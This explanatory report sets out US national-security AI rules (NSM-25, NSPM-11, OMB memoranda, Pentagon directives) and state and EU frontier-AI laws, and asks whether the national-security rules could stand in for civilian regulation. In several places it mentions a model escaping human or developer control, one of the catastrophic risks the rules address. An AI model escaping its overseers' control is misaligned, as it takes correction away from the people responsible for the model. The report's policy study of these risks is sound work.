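# US National-Security AI Rules and Whether They Can Replace Civilian Regulation

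## What are the national-security AI rules, and who writes them?

US national-security AI rules are the statutes, presidential memoranda, departmental policies and contract terms that govern how the armed forces and intelligence agencies develop, buy, test and use AI. They are largely separate from the AI rules for the rest of the federal government. Congress wrote some of them, but the executive branch wrote most of them for itself. It replaced a large part in June 2026, when President Trump rescinded the memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Because the country has no general federal statute on how companies train advanced AI models, it matters how far the national-security rules can regulate that training.

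### Who the rules cover

The largest body under these rules is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The rules also cover the 18 organizations of the Intelligence Community. Some, such as the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon. The Central Intelligence Agency is independent. Others are in departments whose work is mostly civilian. These include the FBI's intelligence branch in the Justice Department and the intelligence offices of the Energy and Homeland Security departments. The Energy Department also designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

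A department of this mixed kind can fall under two sets of rules at once. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, covered the intelligence agencies, and covered other agencies only when they used AI as a component of a national security system. Such a system is roughly a government information system that is classified or that serves intelligence, command or weapons. The memorandum did not cover the Executive Office of the President. Biden ordered the heads of seven departments and the Director of National Intelligence to write guidance for their own organizations.

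Trump's definition is looser. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the "national security enterprise" includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, any other agency that builds, fields or uses a national security system, and those that "otherwise serve a national security role". The memorandum gives no test for that last category, which on its face could include an office that runs no national security system. Neither president's definition includes companies, and the rules apply to companies that supply AI to these agencies mainly through their contracts.

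### The kinds of rule, in order of force

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress; a court can strike it down | Sometimes, where the law gives someone grounds to sue |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The same president or any later one; Congress in part | No |
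| Office of Management and Budget memorandum | The president's budget office | That office, or the president | Ordinarily no |
| Departmental directive | The secretary or deputy secretary | The same officials, or the president by an order to them | Ordinarily no |
| Strategy | The department's leaders | The same leaders, often by letting it lapse | No |
| Contract term | The agency and the supplier | Both by agreement; the government alone by ending the contract | The supplier can; third parties generally cannot |

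Most of the statutes on military AI are provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. A statute outranks everything else in the table, and a new president cannot cancel it, but not every provision is a strong restraint. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives two examples from the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. Section 226 required the Pentagon to review how it could apply AI across its platforms and operations, and to set performance objectives and metrics. Section 909 dealt with recruiting and managing people with digital skills. Both sections instruct a department on its own management. A citizen who thought the Pentagon's metrics were poor would have no obvious claim to bring to court, and Congress has to follow up through hearings, reporting requirements and funding.

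A presidential memorandum has the same substantive legal effect as an executive order, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, because that effect depends on the substance of the president's action rather than its form. Both also stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts again. NSM-25, for example, stayed in force for more than 16 months after Biden's presidency, until Trump ended it with one sentence of NSPM-11.

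According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal introduction for Congress, the president's power to give such orders can come from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president chief executive and commander in chief, or from a law in which Congress delegates power. The source affects how easily Congress can respond. Congress can nullify the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power. When a president relies on Article II, courts apply a test from the Supreme Court's 1952 steel-seizure case, under which presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Trump invoked both "the Constitution and the laws" for NSPM-11. A statute that contradicted it would probably prevail on most points, but a president could contest those that concern command of the armed forces.

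Outsiders can do very little to enforce a memorandum in court. Biden and Trump each ended theirs with the same standard clause, which says the document creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Supreme Court has also held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, does not allow direct review of the president's own actions. Richards explains that a court can still review what an agency does to carry out a presidential order. The plaintiff has to show that the agency broke a statute or the Constitution, because breaking the memorandum would not be enough.

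Part of the text may also be secret. Harold Relyea, a specialist on American government at the Congressional Research Service, explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) that an executive order must almost always appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to have legal effect. Presidents can keep other directives out of the Register. Biden attached a classified annex to NSM-25, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 within 90 days.

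The agencies that a presidential order will bind usually help write it. Richards describes how executive orders are normally written: an official drafts the text, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sends it to interested agencies for comment, often over three rounds, and Justice Department lawyers check the result. Biden used a similar arrangement for the detailed safeguards that accompanied NSM-25 (called the 2024 Framework here). He made the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the departments concerned, responsible for approving them. Involving the agencies makes sense because they know the missions and the classified systems, but it also meant that they negotiated the rules that would bind them.

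The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the rules for civilian agencies' use of AI in its own memoranda. The current one, M-25-21, dates from April 2025, and the White House (2025) announced it together with M-25-22, on buying AI. M-25-21 rescinded M-24-10, which OMB had issued about a year earlier, so this kind of rule can be short-lived too. M-25-21 matters here mostly because it has "certain exclusions" for the Intelligence Community and the Pentagon, according to the law firm Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). Trump nevertheless told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to write a policy for AI in national security systems that would match M-25-21 as far as appropriate.

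At the Pentagon, the secretary or deputy secretary sets policy by directive, as the Department of Defense's *5025.01 Change Summary* records. The best-known directive in this field is 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which cancelled Carter's. A directive binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands, and officers treat it as an order. But the office that signed it can rewrite it, following procedures that the Pentagon also writes, most recently in the Department of War's *DOW Issuances Program* (2026). The president can also order a revision, as Trump did in NSPM-11, which gave the secretary 90 days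 to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

Strategies are weaker still. The Pentagon published its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway in 2022 and a broader strategy for adopting data and AI in 2023. Such documents describe aims and assign tasks, many of them to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the deputy secretary created in December 2021. New leaders can abandon a strategy without repealing it, either by ending funding for the work or by publishing another strategy with different priorities. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still suggesting that Congress ask what resources the responsible-AI framework needed.

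Contract terms have the least legal force because each one binds only the parties that sign it, and none can override a statute. Yet a contract is the only instrument below a statute that a private party can routinely take to court, since a supplier can bring a claim if the government breaks the agreement. Contracts have become more important as the military has grown dependent on commercial models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers should expect the memorandum's broad policies to become contract requirements, according to the law firm Crowell's *National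 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). These terms mostly protect the government's use of the product, and a bystander harmed by that use is not a party to them.

### Rules on using AI and rules on building it

A rule on use applies to a task rather than to the model that performs it. Under the 2024 Framework, an agency had to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to rights, safety or national security. Suppose an intelligence agency used one model both to summarize foreign newspapers and to help label people as suspected terrorists. Covington reports that the Framework listed such labeling as a presumed high-impact use. The newspaper summaries would normally have needed no extra safeguards.

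A rule on building AI applies to the model and its developer. It might require tests before training continues, protection of the finished model against theft, or a report to the government. The national-security rules include some requirements of this kind for weapons, since Directive 3000.09 covers the design and development of autonomous weapon systems as well as their use. But the directive doesn't apply to a general-purpose model that a company trains for all kinds of customers until somebody makes the model part of a weapon. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes NSM-25 as also being largely about how the government would adopt and use AI.

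Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, raise the hardest questions. Biden defined them as systems that perform near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Trump ordered agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national-security staff, but NSPM-11 does not define the term.

The main alternative is to define them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model there is a standard estimate:

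training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the rough number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 operations. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it, but can't measure a benchmark score until there is a model to test. However, better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

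Frontier-scale risks are risks of very large harm that come from a model's general capability, regardless of how an agency uses it. They include loss of human control over a model, theft of the model, and help with mass-casualty weapons. NSM-25 addressed such risks. In it, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models for abilities such as aiding cyberattacks or speeding up work on biological and chemical weapons. Companies took part voluntarily, and the tests were separate from the Framework's rules on how agencies could use AI.

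### Chronology

- November 2012: The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- December 2021: The deputy secretary of defense creates the CDAO, and Congress passes the NDAA for fiscal 2022.
- 2022: The Pentagon publishes its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09 in revised form.
- October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which calls for a national security memorandum.
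- March 2024: OMB issues M-24-10 on civilian agencies' use of AI.
- October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25, and the White House issues the 2024 Framework with it.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 but leaves NSM-25 in force.
- April 2025: OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21.
- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan and signs an order against ideological bias in federal AI.
- September 2025: Trump authorizes the additional name Department of War.
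- May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.

Civilian regulation of a dangerous product normally binds the company that makes it, starts before the product reaches a customer, and leaves enforcement to someone other than the maker or the buyer. To replace it, rules that the government's security agencies write for themselves would at least have to cover frontier models while companies are still building them, and remain binding when a president or cabinet secretary finds them inconvenient.

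## Where do civilian AI rules stop?

Two bodies of civilian rules could in principle reach military and intelligence AI. Federal orders and memoranda govern how agencies use and buy AI, but they don't cover national security systems. State and European laws govern companies that develop frontier models. Those laws still apply to a company that sells to the Pentagon, but they mostly don't regulate how the Pentagon uses the model.

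### Rules for agencies that use AI

In his first term, President Trump set the pattern of exempting national security from civilian AI rules. *Executive Order 13960* (2020) laid down nine principles for federal AI, such as accuracy, traceability and regular monitoring, and required agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. It exempted the Pentagon and any body whose functions lie wholly within the Intelligence Community. It also exempted AI in "defense or national security systems" at every other agency, and let agencies decide for themselves which systems qualified. Trump justified the exemptions by saying that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had already adopted their own ethical principles that year.

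OMB drew the line differently in March 2024, when its memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), applied the civilian rules to the Pentagon's ordinary systems. The memorandum excluded AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System", and the White House later issued the 2024 Framework as a counterpart for that AI. OMB's current memorandum on use, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), repeats the exclusion word for word. Its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), exempts AI "acquired for use as a component of a National Security System" and exempts the intelligence agencies altogether.

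OMB explained in a footnote that other policies govern these systems. The 2024 footnote referred to the forthcoming memorandum that became NSM-25. The 2025 version doesn't mention NSM-25, although it was in force at the time. It names only three policies, all written by the agencies concerned: the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09.

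M-25-21 still applies to the Pentagon's AI outside national security systems. The Pentagon must have a chief AI officer and a governance board, publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, and write a policy on generative AI. It had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses. It doesn't have to publish an AI strategy or list its individual uses. Congress created the exemption from listing uses in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires public inventories until early 2028 but not from the Pentagon. M-24-10 had partly filled this gap by requiring yearly totals of the Pentagon's covered uses, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied. M-25-21 has no such requirement, so outsiders can no longer count on getting even the totals.

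Intelligence agencies have fewer duties under M-25-21. They need not publish inventories or apply the minimum safeguards, though OMB encourages them to adopt the safeguards. Nothing in the memo excuses them from naming a chief AI officer or filing a compliance plan.

For a high-impact use, which M-25-21 defines much as the 2024 Framework did, a civilian agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real use, and prepare plans to reduce the risks;
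- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system and the signature of the person accepting the risk;
- monitor the system afterwards for errors and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
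- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop that use of AI unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilot programs are exempt from the requirements.

None of this applies once the AI is part of a national security system. Nor do the purchasing rules in M-25-22, which require contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. Other rules may still apply, especially to classified data, but the agency no longer has to answer to OMB or the public for these steps.

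Secrecy justifies part of the exclusion. An agency can hardly offer an appeal to the target of a secret wiretap, and a public list of AI tools could help an adversary. But testing, monitoring and operator training don't require public disclosure, and an independent reviewer can hold a security clearance. The inventory law already let agencies withhold protected national-security information, so secrecy alone didn't require exempting the Pentagon completely.

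### What is a national security system?

OMB relies on the definition of "national security system" in section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the U.S. Code. It covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organization acting on its behalf, uses or operates, if the system meets at least one of six tests. The table applies these tests to two imaginary Pentagon systems: a payroll chatbot on an unclassified network and a classified model that analyzes intercepted communications.

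| Test | Payroll chatbot | Intercept model |
|---|---|---|
| Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities | No | Yes |
| It involves cryptologic activities related to national security | No | Yes |
| It involves command and control of military forces | No | Not necessarily |
| It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon | No | No |
| It is critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions | No, because of the exception for routine systems | Yes |
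| Procedures for classified information protect it at all times | No | Yes |

The exception covers routine administrative and business applications, "including payroll, finance, logistics, and personnel management applications". It applies only to the test for systems critical to a mission, so a logistics program that also involves command of troops is still a national security system. So is a payroll program that the Pentagon keeps classified at all times, perhaps because it pays undercover staff.

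The payroll chatbot in the table falls under M-25-21, but what the Pentagon must do depends on what the chatbot does. If it only tells soldiers when they will get paid, its answers are not the basis for any significant decision, and the seven safeguards don't apply. If it determines someone's pay, OMB presumes the use is high-impact. An official who disagreed would have to explain why in writing, and the Pentagon would have to publish a summary.

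The intercept model clearly qualifies for exclusion because it meets four of the tests, and meeting one is enough. If the National Security Agency runs it, OMB's safeguards would not apply even without the exclusion for national security systems, because the agency is part of the Intelligence Community.

Suppose the Pentagon licenses one commercial model for both payroll and intercept analysis, and installs separate copies on the payroll network and a classified network. The statutory definition of a national security system applies to systems, and OMB's exclusion covers AI only while it is a component of such a system. The civilian rules therefore cover the payroll copy but not the classified one. The Pentagon might have to test the payroll copy and assess its impact, but OMB would require nothing for the copy that analyzes intercepts, where a mistake could do much more damage. If both jobs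 ran on a single shared system, the intelligence work would probably exempt the whole system from M-25-21. M-25-22 has no rule for a single purchase that serves both purposes. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies make this a practical problem.

Agencies also have trouble deciding which of their systems count as national security systems. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It requires every agency to inventory its national security systems each year, and it created a working group to resolve which systems at civilian agencies belong on the list. The inventories go to the director of the National Security Agency, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish them or to identify the AI in each system.

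For cybersecurity, NSPM-12 also uses a wider definition that adds systems holding information whose loss or disruption would have a debilitating effect on the mission of the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. M-25-21 uses only the narrower definition, so a sensitive but unclassified Pentagon system could need NSPM-12's stricter cybersecurity and still fall under OMB's AI safeguards.

### Rules for companies that build frontier models

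OMB's memoranda do not regulate what a company does before an agency buys or uses its model, but laws in several states and the European Union do. The table sets out three of these laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | General-purpose models; "systemic risk" presumed above 10^25 operations |
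| Which companies | All developers of such models; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers that place models on the EU market |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; register with the state | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and protect models against theft |
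| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

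California's law covers some models before anyone can buy them. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model of the required size, and the largest companies must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the law mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own safety plans, and it sets no level of risk above which they must stop training.

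New York moved close to California's model. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the RAISE Act that substantially overhauled the one from December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue replaced computing as the test for which developers count as large, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The 10^26 threshold for a frontier model remains.

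Illinois went further than California and New York, neither of which requires outside audits. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

### Defense under the developer laws

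California's treatment of defense depends on how it defines catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes this as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by, for example, helping with mass-casualty weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without supervision or escaping its developer's control. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exemption that was added by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's amended law has the same exclusion, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)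 shows.

This wording exempts one kind of risk, but the company and its model remain covered. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must still publish a framework and report incidents, but the framework need not address the risk that the military will lawfully use the model in an attack that kills more than 50 people. Unlawful federal activity is not exempt. The text does not settle whether the exclusion applies when a model escapes human control during a lawful military operation. The government might argue that the whole episode was part of its lawful activity, while a state could reply that the escape was not government activity.

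California's law also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. It lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. A secrecy clause covering a classified deployment might therefore block some disclosures about that deployment, but would not excuse the company from publishing a framework for the rest of its work.

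If the federal government trained a frontier model itself, the states could do very little. Under a constitutional doctrine dating to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a state can't regulate federal operations directly unless Congress clearly allows it. This limits California, New York and Illinois, whatever their statutes say. The revenue tests would also fit a federal agency badly, since its money comes from appropriations. Private contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity, but a state may not use rules for contractors to control the government's own operations.

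The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a company that offers the same general-purpose model to European businesses and the Pentagon still has a provider's duties under the Act, although the Act does not govern the Pentagon's use. A model that a contractor trains only for the Pentagon and never places on the EU market is outside the Act.

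The developer laws therefore cover more than OMB's memoranda do when a commercial model handles both payroll and intercepts. If the model is large enough, California law imposes duties on its developer that begin with training and apply regardless of which network the Pentagon later puts the model on.

### Is there a federal law on frontier developers?

As of December 2026, no general federal statute covers frontier developers. States have presented their own laws as a response to that absence, and the office of the Governor of California (2025) said that SB 53 "fills this gap." Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law also allows for possible federal standards. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own,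 and a developer can then comply by meeting the federal requirements instead. A federal national-security rule could qualify only if it required comparable reports from developers and aimed at the same catastrophic risks, so a rule about how an agency uses a model it has bought would not qualify.

Trump wants a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes his executive order of December 11, 2025 as the federal backdrop to those laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation that would override many of them. California's law remains in force because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute and Congress has not acted.

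## What did the October 2024 memorandum and its framework require?

Biden had no federal statute on frontier developers to rely on, so he used NSM-25 both to arrange voluntary tests of the most advanced commercial models and to limit how national-security agencies could use AI. The limits on agencies were mandatory, and most of them were in the 2024 Framework.

### Origin and aims

The memorandum, NSM-25, originated in Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023). The national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff had 270 days, until late July 2024, to submit a draft to the president. Biden signed the final version on October 24. The draft had to cover AI in national security systems and AI for military or intelligence purposes, and include specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate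 contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI, which is the main subject of the memorandum's classified annex, according to unnamed senior officials in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the evening before the release.

Biden set three aims:

- **Lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.** This part of the memorandum dealt with visas for AI specialists, electricity for data centers and the testing of frontier models. It also told agencies to help protect companies' AI secrets from foreign spies.
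- **Put powerful AI to work for national security, with safeguards.** Agencies had to revise their hiring policies, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. The Framework also belongs here.
- **Build international agreement on how to govern AI.** The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy.

Much of the memorandum was about adopting AI faster. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, made that point in expert reactions that Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published the day after the release. He counted 22 uses of "human rights" and 45 of "safety" in the memorandum, and warned that readers might forget its underlying purpose of preparing agencies to build AI into all their military, intelligence and police work.

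### Tests of frontier models

The US military had paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, radar and the internet, but private companies paid for frontier AI. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, said the government therefore had "very little control over what companies put out", according to the transcript in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Biden made testing of frontier AI voluntary. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, became the main point of contact for developers and led the unclassified tests. Agencies with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks were to run the classified tests.

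| Risk | Who was responsible | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious autonomous behavior, and automated building of other models that can do these things | AI Safety Institute (unclassified) | Seek to test at least two frontier models before their public release | April 22, 2025 |
| Offensive cyber operations | National Security Agency (classified) | Develop the ability to test models quickly | February 21, 2025 |
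| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department (classified and unclassified) | Seek to develop the ability to test models quickly | February 21, 2025 |
| | | Complete first evaluations, within 30 days of receiving a model | April 22, 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy and Homeland Security departments with the AI Safety Institute (classified) | Write a roadmap for future tests | May 22, 2025 |
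| | Energy Department | Start a pilot project for classified tests | July 21, 2025 |

The Energy Department had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of data, which can make a model better at a dangerous task. Every agency that tested models had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days. The institute had until April 22, 2025 to publish guidance for developers on managing these risks, and until July 21 to send the president its first yearly report on the test findings.

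If a test showed that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and recommend fixes. NSM-25 gave it no power to delay a release. Even the target of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". The timing also limited the tests, because a test shortly before release comes after most of the training. A model that a company kept for internal use would have had no release, and so no pre-release test.

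When a reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' safety commitments binding, an official answered that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum mostly concerned commitments the government could make about its own use of AI. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts the memorandum's voluntary testing through a civilian body with Trump's later decision to bring testing in-house.

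Under the Framework, the agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, had to decide whether it was suitable for a particular national-security job. A model that did well in every weapons test could therefore still need a separate assessment before an intelligence agency used it to choose whom to watch.

### What the Framework covered

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI used as a component of a national security system, including AI that an agency had built, bought or used for years. It applied only to the functions that relied on AI, not to the rest of the information system. It did not cover basic research, controlled testing or trials of a product before purchase. For autonomous weapons, it referred agencies to Directive 3000.09.

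Together, the Framework and M-24-10, OMB's civilian memorandum at the time, were meant to cover all federal use of AI. But outsiders often could not tell which of the two applied to a program, as Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complained in Just Security. That made it hard to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

### Prohibited uses

Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

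- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free speech or assembly;
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
- detect or infer someone's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who consent;
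- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the AI has gone through rigorous testing and trained staff oversee the estimates;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or admission to the country;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
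- remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The nuclear item restated the administration's existing position. Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that Biden and President Xi Jinping of China renewed their commitment to the same principle three weeks later. Congress also has its own statutory policy on the subject. The item still allowed AI in nuclear command, as long as a human stayed involved in the critical steps.

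The items on free speech and discrimination banned only what was already unlawful. Qualifying words limited several others. Patel called most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped" and objected to "solely" in the first item, because an agency can usually cite another reason for targeting a person. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made the same objection in Just Security, and wrote that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar limits in this way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, was encouraged that the list existed and that it included emotion detection, despite the exceptions.

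The objection is strongest for the items on speech and discrimination. It is weaker for the ban on AI making final immigration decisions. That ban rules out a tempting way to clear a backlog of cases, and an agency can't avoid it by citing a second motive.

On the press call, before critics had seen the list, officials argued that staff who don't know what the law allows tend to avoid new technology, so clear prohibitions would speed up adoption. Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2024), said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* that "uncertainty breeds caution" and pointed out that early safety standards had let trains run faster. On this view, even restating existing law is useful, since an analyst can check a short list more easily than a body of constitutional cases. But the argument works only if the list is clear, and an analyst would still need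 a lawyer to interpret a phrase such as "lawful and justified reason".

### High-impact uses and their safeguards

Agencies had to check every existing or planned use of AI against the definition of high impact. Any use that controlled or significantly influenced one of these activities was presumed to meet it:

- identifying or tracking people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or police action;
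- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights;
- determining someone's immigration status or admission;
- the activities that M-24-10 listed as affecting rights or safety, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration;
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon;
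- running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight in dangerous ways;
- producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Department heads could add categories to both lists and had to publish any unclassified additions. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite concern from Patel and Toomey. He wrote in Just Security that officials should keep reviewing the categories to avoid unduly limiting a fast-moving technology while China ignored such limits.

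From April 22, 2025, an agency could use high-impact AI only if it followed minimum practices. Most of these resembled OMB's safeguards for civilian agencies, such as a written assessment, realistic tests, operator training and monitoring. The agency also had to look for unlawful bias, guard against operators relying too heavily on the system, and make particular people accountable for decisions. Staff needed a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses, and senior leaders had to approve the riskiest uses.

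Unlike OMB's rules, the Framework generally gave the people affected no right to notice or an appeal, which Toomey called "a huge hole". The White House made an exception for government employees and people with government job offers. If AI helped an agency decide to fire someone or deny them access to classified information, the agency had to notify that person where the law allowed and offer a human review where practicable. The drafters therefore accepted that notice was sometimes possible even in secret work, but they did not extend it to others, such as a traveler whom AI had helped put on a watchlist.

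### Officials, records and waivers

Each agency had 60 days, until December 23, 2024, to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board if it did not already have them. The officer advised the agency's leaders, oversaw compliance and normally chaired the board. The board brought together senior officials responsible for areas such as law, privacy, cybersecurity, budgets and the agency's main mission. Agencies also had to set standard training requirements for people who built, used or supervised AI, for officials who decided whether to deploy it, and for privacy and civil liberties officers.

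Every year an agency had to send the national security adviser a list of its high-impact uses, with their purposes, benefits and risks. It did not have to publish the list.

The chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular application. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"; or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. Liang noted that waivers were not available for prohibited uses.

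### An example: flagging people for surveillance

An intelligence agency might want a language model to read social-media posts and intercepted messages and flag people for surveillance. The system involves intelligence activities, so it is a national security system and the Framework applies.

The agency first checks the prohibitions. It can't have the model flag people just because they joined an anti-war protest. If the model flags protesters who have also traveled to a conflict zone, protest is no longer the sole basis and the first prohibition probably doesn't apply. Patel and Toomey identified this weakness. The agency would also need a "lawful and justified reason" to score messages for anger, since that infers an emotional state.

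Next, the agency decides whether the use is high impact. The model labels people as possible security threats, and the label could affect their constitutional rights, so the use is presumed to be high impact if the model significantly influences who is put under surveillance. The agency would struggle to argue that analysts make every decision if they only looked at people the model had flagged.

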